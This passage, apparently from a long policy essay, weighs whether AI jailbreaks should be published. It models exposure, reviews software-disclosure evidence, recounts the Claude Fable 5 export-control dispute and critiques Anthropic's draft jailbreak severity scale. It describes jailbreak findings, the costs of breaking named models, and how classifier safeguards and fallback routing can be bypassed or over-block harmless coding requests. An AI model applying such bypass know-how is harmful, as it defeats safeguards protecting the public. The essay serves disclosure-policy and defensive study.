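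Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, all of them would publish. Shevlane and Dafoe want each researcher to consider what the whole field should do. A jailbreaker can still fairly argue that criminals already have a method, but not that a rival is about to post it.

### An example with invented numbers

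Suppose ten criminal groups want a jailbreak for a hosted chatbot, and each has a 2% chance per week of finding it on its own. One group having a working jailbreak for one week is one group-week of exposure. If the finder publishes the jailbreak and the developer fixes it in two weeks, all ten groups have it for two weeks, or 20 group-weeks.

If the finder reports it privately, a group gets the jailbreak only by discovering it. The chance that a particular group has it by week *t* is 1 − 0.98^*t*. Counting the week of discovery as a full week, the expected exposure before a fix in week *T* is:

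10 × [(1 − 0.98^1) + (1 − 0.98^2) + … + (1 − 0.98^*T*)]

This exposure comes to about 7 group-weeks if the developer takes eight weeks to fix the jailbreak and about 200 if it does nothing for a year. Private reporting is better than publication if the fix arrives within about 14 weeks, and worse after that. Exposure grows faster the longer the delay lasts, because more groups find the jailbreak and those that have it keep it. Doubling the wait from eight weeks to sixteen raises the exposure from 7 group-weeks to 25.

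The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row after the first in this table changes one of them.

| Assumption | Published | Private, fixed in 8 weeks | Private, unfixed for a year | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 7 | 201 | 14 weeks |
| Each group has a 0.5% chance per week | 20 | 2 | 63 | 28 weeks |
| Each group has a 10% chance per week | 20 | 29 | 430 | 6 weeks |
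| The first group to find it shares it with the rest at once | 20 | 44 | 475 | 5 weeks |
| Publication also arms 100 groups that could never have found it | 220 | 7 | 201 | 55 weeks |
| The fix takes eight weeks even after publication | 80 | 7 | 201 | 31 weeks |

Publishing a jailbreak is easier to justify when it is easy to find and criminals share it among themselves, because secrecy then protects very little. The case for secrecy is stronger when many attackers could copy a published jailbreak but couldn't find it on their own. If publication lets 100 more groups copy the jailbreak, two weeks of publicity cause more exposure than a year in which the flaw stays secret and unfixed.

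In this example, publishing can reduce exposure only if it leads the developer to fix the flaw sooner; otherwise it increases exposure. To justify publishing, a finder therefore needs reason to think the developer would ignore a private report or act on it much more slowly. Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to SpaceXAI would be such a reason, while a developer's record of fixing flaws quickly would favor reporting privately.

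The result can also change when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose it works on four, and exposure is counted separately for each. If publication leads all four to fix it in two weeks, the total is 80 group-weeks. If the finder tells only one company, which takes eight weeks to fix it, and the other three don't learn of it for a year, the total is about 610. Telling all four privately gives about 28 if each takes eight weeks. So when a jailbreak affects several companies, the finder has a strong reason to tell them all, but a reason to publish only if the finder can't reach them.

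For an open-weight model, no fix can reach copies that people have already downloaded, so publication gives all ten groups the jailbreak permanently. That amounts to 520 group-weeks of access in the first year, compared with about 200 if the finder keeps quiet. The gap widens after that but never exceeds 490 group-weeks, because every group eventually finds the jailbreak anyway. Publication therefore gives each group the jailbreak an average of 49 weeks earlier. Secrecy is worthwhile if defenders use those weeks, for example to add filters to hosted copies or to train a better successor.

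Nobody knows the true values of these numbers for any real jailbreak. Exposure also doesn't measure harm, since a group that wants to write spam counts the same as one that wants to build a bomb. The example is most useful for identifying what a finder needs to know before deciding.

### What happened after software disclosures

Evidence on how attackers respond to publication comes mostly from software, where researchers can count attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They classed a flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

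The researchers compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones, to separate the effect of publication from a general rise or fall in hacking. They estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day and that patching a published flaw removed 0.48.

Both figures look unreliable because the table behind them seems to contain an error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the table's averages gives an increase of about 0.3 attacks a day from publication and almost no effect from patching. Even the 0.3 comes mainly from a steep drop in attacks on secret flaws after the first period, not from a rise in attacks on published ones.

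In a regression that allowed for differences between flaws, periods and locations, Arora and colleagues also found that published flaws attracted 0.11 more attacks per day than secret flaws, and patched flaws attracted 0.17 more than published ones. They think patches showed attackers where the flaw was, while many users were slow to install them. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was released at the same time, and 40 days after when there was none. But when they also allowed for the age of each flaw and patch, patching a known flaw reduced attacks.

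Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and the honeypots recorded attempted attacks rather than damage. The study gives modest support to the idea that publication attracts attackers, but its numbers should not be used in calculations about jailbreaks. The finding on patches may not apply to jailbreaks either. Attackers exploit the delay between a patch's release and its installation, and a hosted chatbot has no such delay because the developer changes it for everyone at once.

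A later study, summarized in course notes from Temple University, compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more of the possible targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. Attackers were more active when a flaw was new and less active later. If jailbreaks followed this pattern, full disclosure would be particularly harmful when the fix is slow, because much of the misuse would happen before the fix arrived.

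The studies also offer some evidence that publicity speeds up fixes. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work by Arora, Telang and two others, who found in records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus that vendors released patches sooner when disclosure came early. Another study they cite found that software companies lost market value when flaws in their products became public, which would give vendors a reason to hurry. An AI company may feel similar pressure but have no complete fix to release.

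### The PHP leak of October 2026

A recent leak in ordinary software shows how hard it is to tell what early publicity causes. PHP is a programming language that many websites use. In October 2026 its maintainers were about to fix two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a website's server.

Secrecy had already failed once by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that a PHP developer noticed one of the flaws in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the team spent months unable to choose. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, later blamed the team's decision process and lack of resources.

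Outside researchers then found a way to exploit the flaw. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the resulting advisory to 27 August and the public fix to 21 October, about eight weeks later. The first attempt to repair the flaw had stalled without an outside report, and the second succeeded with one. That fits the case for outside testing, although by then the researchers had also shown that the danger was real.

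On 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread on forums and social media, without technical details. A few hours later, Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies had already spread. PHP brought the release of the fix forward by one day. According to Constantin, PHP did not release the fix immediately because the distributors who package PHP were still preparing it, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

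Many people therefore knew something was seriously wrong before they could do much about it. Some of the advice was also misleading. Daubois writes that the most common suggestion, switching off one setting, helped against only one of the two flaws, and that none of the write-ups Daubois read included the official advisory's first recommendation for the other. Even on the day of release, some operators were still working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

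Some of the attacks began before the public leak, so the leak cannot have caused them. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the reference numbers spread. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves or heard about them through an earlier, less public leak.

Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out on 21 October. It followed both the leak and the official release, which included technical details and a patch that attackers could study. By 4 November, a headline in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers. Dates alone cannot show how many of these later attackers learned from the video, how many from the patch, and how many already knew.

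The leak brought the fix forward by only a day, because the work was nearly finished. Publicity in 2024 might have saved much more time, but it would have exposed a flaw that the team had no agreed way to repair. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release, and that the maintainers had a fix ready about four weeks later. That is half the eight weeks of the private process, but the flaws may not have been equally hard to repair, since the October fix for the first one changed 390 files.

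Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the November updates also addressed an incomplete October fix for PHP2Shell. A fix for a jailbreak could be incomplete too, so it would be wise for a jailbreaker who waits for one to test it before publishing.

A leaked jailbreak could be worse than the PHP leak in one respect, because a screenshot of a successful jailbreak conversation may contain the entire method. In the PHP leak, attackers could learn very little from the reference numbers, and even the video showed that an attack worked but not necessarily how to repeat it.

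### How much a published jailbreak adds

The harm from publishing a jailbreak depends on its uplift, meaning what it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the testing organization that Gleave runs, provides useful public evidence on this by comparing how much it would cost an attacker to break four leading models' safeguards.

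The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. They ran several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions for each model, covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated what an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

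Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. For Grok, developing a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and developing one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

Publishing a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in July 2026 would therefore have saved a well-equipped attacker very little effort. Some of the working components came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI thinks a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Publishing a jailbreak for either of the two stronger models would have helped attackers much more, because it would have spared them a long and possibly unsuccessful search. So publication is most dangerous for the models whose developers have worked hardest on their safeguards.

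The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and makes little effort. Someone without the toolkit might gain a lot from a finished prompt, even for a weak model. An expert might gain less, because for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold. The $14,000 figure is also specific to FAR.AI's methods. A few days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

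Attackers can also switch models. If Grok 4.5 would answer a question after $58 of effort, a published jailbreak that gets the same answer from Fable 5 gives them almost nothing new. The jailbreak helps them a lot if Fable 5 can do something that the easily broken models cannot. To judge this, a finder would need to compare the models' abilities as well as their safeguards, which may be difficult for outsiders.

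Published prompts also vary in how long they keep working. The prewritten public prompts that GAO's investigators tried failed on all four chatbots, but common techniques still worked. This suggests that developers had blocked those prompts, or that the prompts had otherwise stopped working, while the underlying weaknesses remained.

FAR.AI found the opposite with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from a Chinese developer. *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked on the new model without changes. The model refused every harmful request testers made directly, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time in every subject. DeepSeek could have tried the public jailbreak on its new model before release, whether or not anyone had reported it. So publicity doesn't guarantee a fix, and someone who publishes a jailbreak to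 force one may only help attackers.

The leaderboard is an example of publishing results while limiting detail about the method. FAR.AI named the models and gave the costs, but released only excerpts of the jailbreaks and withheld some attacks. It also said every weakness it found belonged to a known class with existing defences, some already used in other companies' products. This information is useful to developers and gives customers a reason to complain to the makers of the weaker models. Criminals can also use the leaderboard to choose which models to try first, though they could probably learn that cheaply themselves.

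### Tracing misuse to a publication

To show that publishing a jailbreak caused misuse, an investigator would have to show that the attacker used that jailbreak, learned it from the publication or a copy, and would not otherwise have had it in time for the attack. Evidence that criminals use jailbreaks does not by itself establish any of these points. Even if all three were established, the model's answers might have contributed little to the attack.

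Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports about Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals. Boko Haram's training was reportedly meant to help its members troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not connect either group's techniques to a particular publication, and Boko Haram's members might have copied public prompts, adapted them or invented their own.

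The report about Boko Haram does bear on how jailbreaks spread. A group that runs training sessions passes its methods on, so a jailbreak one member discovers may soon reach many others. This makes an unpublished jailbreak less likely to stay secret. It also widens the audience for a published one, since a member who can follow a technical post may be able to teach people who can't.

Criminals can also buy unpublished jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market. A private sale could be worse than publication, because the buyer gets the jailbreak and the developer doesn't find out about it. This is a reason to pay finders and answer their reports, but it only weakly supports publishing their prompts.

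Other documented misuse did not obviously depend on published jailbreaks. The state-linked groups that Anthropic and Google caught posed as security staff or students, a tactic they might have read about but could easily have thought of themselves.

The lack of a clearly traced case is only weak evidence that publication is harmless. Outsiders cannot see the prompts that criminals send, and a company has little reason to announce that a jailbreak it failed to fix helped someone commit a crime. A company could settle much of the question by counting how often a jailbreak, or a close variant, appeared in its logs before and after someone published it. For comparison, it could do the same for jailbreaks that testers had reported privately at about the same time, much as Arora and colleagues used secret flaws. It would have to exclude researchers and curious readers, who would also try a newly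 published prompt. Use before publication would show that some people already had the jailbreak. A rise afterwards among accounts the company later banned for serious misuse would be much better evidence of harm than anything now public.

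## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and how jailbreaks are graded

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models three days after their release. The government treated the finding as a national security problem, while Anthropic thought weaker models could do everything it showed. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic has since proposed one. Under the draft scale, publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score.

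### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's safeguards as the strongest the company had put on a model. If its classifiers detect a request in a dangerous area such as hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

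Pliny the Liberator's screenshots appeared on X shortly after the launch. Pliny said they showed Fable 5 giving useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of these outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic's view was that Pliny had got past the model's conversational refusals, which it considered a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. It held that Pliny had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

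Anthropic may well be right that what Pliny found was harmless, but "not a jailbreak" is a strange description of it. The company's later draft scale defines jailbreaks as unusual prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counts safety training as a safeguard. By that definition, Pliny did find a jailbreak of Fable 5.

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of Amazon's report and responded by imposing export controls on both models on Friday 12 June.

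The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, that included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return for selected US organizations. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an unnamed source who put the number at more than 100, including many Fortune 500 companies. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared more about who was using a model than about how well it refused harmful requests, since Fable 5 had better safeguards but was open to anyone.

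The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

### The administration's account and Anthropic's

The administration partly blamed Anthropic's behaviour for the export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Reuters describes a broader worry that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse powerful AI systems. That worry extended to OpenAI, which said on 26 June that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting it to a small group of vetted partners.

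The case for acting quickly is reasonable. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and Amazon had found a way past some of those safeguards within days. An official who read Amazon's report that week could not have known whether the same method would soon work for something worse.

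Anthropic disagreed with the order from the start. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Following US Export Control* (2026), the company said it had reviewed the technique and found that it was narrow and exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government, and ran the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic names, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

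These tests are the best public evidence on the dispute, and they favour Anthropic. If a Chinese model can already do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese users protects very little. But Anthropic ran the tests while it was under investigation, and they covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, so they could not show what a more determined person might have achieved with the same technique.

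Anthropic also calls the exposed behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which describes the list of vulnerabilities better than the exploit. In its guide to Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic rates finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low-risk, but treats developing exploits as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. The exploit was a short demonstration, far from a finished attack, and other models could write the same one. Still, in that one case the safeguards seem to have let through something Anthropic meant them to block.

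It is harder to determine whether Anthropic refused to act. The official complained about the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Anthropic says it "moved quickly" to address the bypass, but its timeline describes the work it did after 12 June and doesn't mention any warning or reply before then. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic might have thought the finding trivial, been slow to respond or declined to, and then worked hard once it had lost its product. The correspondence from those three days would settle the question.

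By the end of the month, both sides sounded friendlier. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a 26 June letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that their negotiations had made "significant progress". Anthropic called the outcome constructive. It promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It also asked for binding rules applied equally to every frontier developer. The day after the order, Hendrix (2026) had argued in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the episode showed the need for a more stable regulatory system.

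### What the new filter blocks

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

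The 99% figure applies to only one technique. Even for that technique, if the filter stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and 100 of them might draw attention to the account, so the true chance could be much lower. Getting through also matters less if the resulting answers are as vague as Anthropic says.

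Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic admits the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no rate for these mistakes, but even a small one could affect many people. If programmers sent a million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly stopped one more in every thousand, it would interrupt 1,000 extra requests a day. A security practitioner gives an example in the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and the classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

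When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse some of these requests, but if Anthropic's comparison is right, the new filter does little to hinder attackers. The filter's main value may have been to reassure the government.

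The filter is therefore a poor example of a jailbreak finding that made the public safer, but it shows how much disruption a finding can cause when nobody agrees on its importance. Fable 5's users lost access to the model for almost three weeks over something that, according to Anthropic, they could have done with Haiku.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic says there is no agreed standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to intervene. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

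Anthropic first separates jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution. More serious jailbreaks unlock dangerous behaviour, and can be narrow or universal. At the end of June, Anthropic believed that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had been minor and that nobody had yet found a universal one.

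Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale then scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
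| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help a skilled attacker, while ease of weaponization depends on how much prompting skill the user needs. A simple one-sentence prompt that produces a beginner's hacking tutorial would score low for gain and high for ease. A technique that takes an expert prompter a week, but then lets the model find flaws no other tool can find, would score high for gain and low for ease.

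Anthropic also rates a jailbreak's capability gain lower when the attacker needs expertise to separate the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. For example, if a jailbroken model suggests 50 vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker has to work out which two.

Anthropic adds the four scores and sorts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A critical jailbreak would therefore be 27 times as serious as a low one if "several" means three, or 125 times if it means five.

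Adding scores can measure something that grows this fast because adding on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The harm a jailbreak can do is plausibly the product of how many attackers have the technique, how many attacks each can carry out with it, and how much the model's help adds to each attack.

Multiplication also explains why the scoring stops when capability gain is zero. A technique that adds nothing to what attackers can already do is harmless however many people have it, just as any number multiplied by zero is zero. If the scores were simply added, a famous technique that works on every task at the first attempt could get full marks on three axes and a serious total, even if it only reproduced what any free tool can do. Anthropic therefore checks capability gain first and gives such a technique CJS-0 without looking at the other axes.

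Anthropic can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can never lower it. It might raise the level if a narrow jailbreak uncovered a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with others that were still open.

A developer grading a jailbreak of its own product has a reason to want a low grade, so a rule against lowering the result is sensible. But the rule applies only after someone has chosen the four scores, and the developer could still choose low ones. A zero for capability gain would be the most effective, because it ends the calculation.

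The Fable 5 dispute was about the capability gain that this score measures. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, that gain was zero or close to it. With the scale, the government would have known what to measure, but officials who distrusted Anthropic would have had no more reason to accept the company's score than its press statements. The score could settle such a dispute only if an outside body, perhaps the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared the models.

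Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Very few jailbreaks will be this severe, and the scale will be more useful for the rest.

### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is software that many programs use to keep logs. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021. Attackers could use it to steal data, install ransomware and do almost anything else.

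Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which someone jailbreaks an AI model to find Log4Shell. Two versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is then large, and the jailbreak gets a serious rating. It might also qualify for a higher level than the sum gives, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one reason to raise the level.

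In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three versions, and only the tools available to others change.

The change can be quick. Log4j's maintainers released a patch in December 2021, so Anthropic's assumption that nothing else could find the flaw could have been true for only part of that month. In a February report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum similarly wrote that AI capabilities considered advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

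If a jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero because ordinary tools have caught up, there is much less reason to forbid its finder from describing it. A confidentiality agreement with no end date would keep that ban in place. Before describing the technique, the finder would still need to check that it doesn't unlock something more dangerous in a newer model, since a CJS score applies only to a jailbreak of a particular model at a particular time.

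The baseline can also understate how serious a jailbreak is. If "existing tools" includes whatever attackers can get from an easily jailbroken rival such as Grok 4.5, one careless company lowers the severity ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks. That would be a bad reason for the other companies to leave their flaws unfixed, because the careless company might fix its model later.

### How publication changes the score

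A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the model and the technique are unchanged.

The table below uses invented scores to show how much this could matter. It assumes every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
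|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help, narrow and awkward to use, confidential | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The same jailbreak after publication | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Slight help, narrow and very awkward to use, public | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| No help beyond existing tools, public | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | CJS-0 |

Publishing a jailbreak adds as many points here as raising its capability gain from none to the maximum. A secret jailbreak that helps experts gets the same total as a public one that barely helps anyone. Equal totals could be right if very many people use the public jailbreak, but most people would want the company to fix the secret one sooner.

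The rule is mostly fair as a measure of present risk. Publishing a technique lets more attackers use it, though nobody has good figures on how often published jailbreaks lead to misuse. The score rises no matter who publishes the jailbreak, whether a criminal on a forum or an academic. If a technique is so easy to find that it is effectively public, it should already score the maximum under this rule, so publishing it adds nothing.

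The draft is inconsistent on this last point, however. If a trusted tester privately reports a jailbreak that a novice could find in an afternoon, it should get full marks because it is easy to find, but also zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Full marks would be better, because other people can still find the jailbreak, and a developer who scored it at zero might take too long to fix it.

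Another problem is that somebody has to decide which reporters are "trusted", and in practice that will probably be the developer. A technique might get a higher score if a stranger reports it than if a contractor does, even if both keep it equally secret. This may be reasonable when the company knows nothing about the stranger, but it also makes independent testing look more dangerous than invited testing.

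The rule could be used to discourage publication if people judged testers by the score. A company could say that its model's flaw was only medium severity until an irresponsible researcher made it critical by publishing it. A government could do more damage by tying controls to a severity level. After June 2026, a tester might reasonably worry that a blog post would push a jailbreak over the threshold and cause everyone who uses the model to lose access. The score would also be an incomplete basis for judging a decision to publish, because it counts the attackers who learn from a publication but not the other developers who could fix the same flaw.

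On the other hand, the rule could encourage publication. A privately reported finding gets a lower score, so it may be fixed later if developers deal with the highest scores first. Someone whose report has gone unanswered could raise its priority by posting the technique online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want responsible finders to have a better option than X, and scoring a finding lower because its finder kept quiet could work against that.

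Conventional software scoring avoids some of this by keeping changeable facts separate. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic's scale resembles, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* puts a flaw's constant qualities in a Base group and those that change over time, such as whether attackers have working code, in a Threat group. CVSS uses worst-case threat values until someone supplies that information.

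Under CVSS 4.0, a flaw's starting score already allows for the possibility that attackers have working code for it. An analyst can lower the score by showing that they don't, but publishing the flaw can't raise it above that starting point on the Threat measure. Anthropic's draft instead starts with the most favourable assumption for a confidential jailbreak, and the rating gets worse if the jailbreak becomes public.

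Anthropic could fix this by giving each confidential jailbreak two severity levels, one for now and one for once it is public. Developers could see how bad a leak might be and plan for it. Finders could see how much harm publication might do, and if the two levels were the same, the company would have little reason to ask them not to publish. Anthropic could still use the current level to decide which fixes are most urgent, provided that private reporters don't wait indefinitely.

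### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which six large developers share findings, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes.

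Scores for those three qualities need not change when someone publishes a jailbreak, because the technique gives an attacker the same help with the same tasks however many people know it. A rating based only on those qualities would be closer to the Base group in CVSS, and companies would find it harder to use against testers who publish. It would also be less useful for judging how urgent a fix was, so a company would need to know separately whether attackers already had the technique.

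The Forum's involvement gives the idea wider support, since OpenAI and Meta are members too. But four other members, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, were already working on the Glasswing draft, so the Forum's proposal is hardly independent confirmation that the approach is right. Two similar scales could also confuse people if a jailbreak is rated "high" on one and "medium" on the other.

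### Lessons from software scoring

Security practitioners have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and many are unhappy with how organizations apply it. Resilient Cyber supports a common scale for jailbreaks but warns against repeating the mistakes made with software. It cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process that also considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system.

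A second system for scoring software flaws estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, one version let organizations cover the same amount of risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. The CJS scale has no such forecast. Its discoverability axis rates how easily attackers could get a technique, not how likely they are to use it.

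A forecast for jailbreaks would be difficult to build without the developers' help, because attempts to use a jailbreak on a hosted chatbot appear mainly in the developer's logs. Developers would have to share at least summary figures, which outsiders could not easily check.

Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that the scale ignores where a model is used. The same jailbreak might make a customer service chatbot say something foolish, but let an attacker damage a company's systems if the model can operate them without supervision. This matters a great deal to a bank deciding whether to switch off its AI agent, but less to a government deciding whether to restrict a model everywhere, because the government has to consider all the model's uses at once. Anthropic's scale suits the government's decision better, and a bank would have to add its own assessment of how it uses the model. Resilient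 Cyber expects that most organizations won't do this, as most didn't with CVSS.

The article also objects to developers owning the scale that others will use to judge their products. It would prefer that an established standards group own it, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer discloses being a founding member of the scoring project, which also has members from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale there would therefore reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

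Moving the scale to a standards group would not by itself make the scores more reliable. The group could write excellent rules for capability gain and still have to accept a developer's word about what its model did. In June, the hardest thing to establish was whether other models could match Fable 5, and outsiders would have needed Amazon's prompts to check.

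## Findings about dangerous biological and cyber capabilities

A severity scale for jailbreaks rates methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. A tester who bypasses them may also obtain a dangerous answer and evidence that the model has a dangerous capability. The method, the answer and the evidence each carry a different risk if published, and the developer can repair only the gap in the safeguards.

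### Three things a tester may hold

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to give expert advice on growing a dangerous microbe. The tester now has the prompt, the advice, and good reason to think the model can provide more than a textbook does. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011), a philosopher then at Oxford, offers terms for telling these apart. He sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes.

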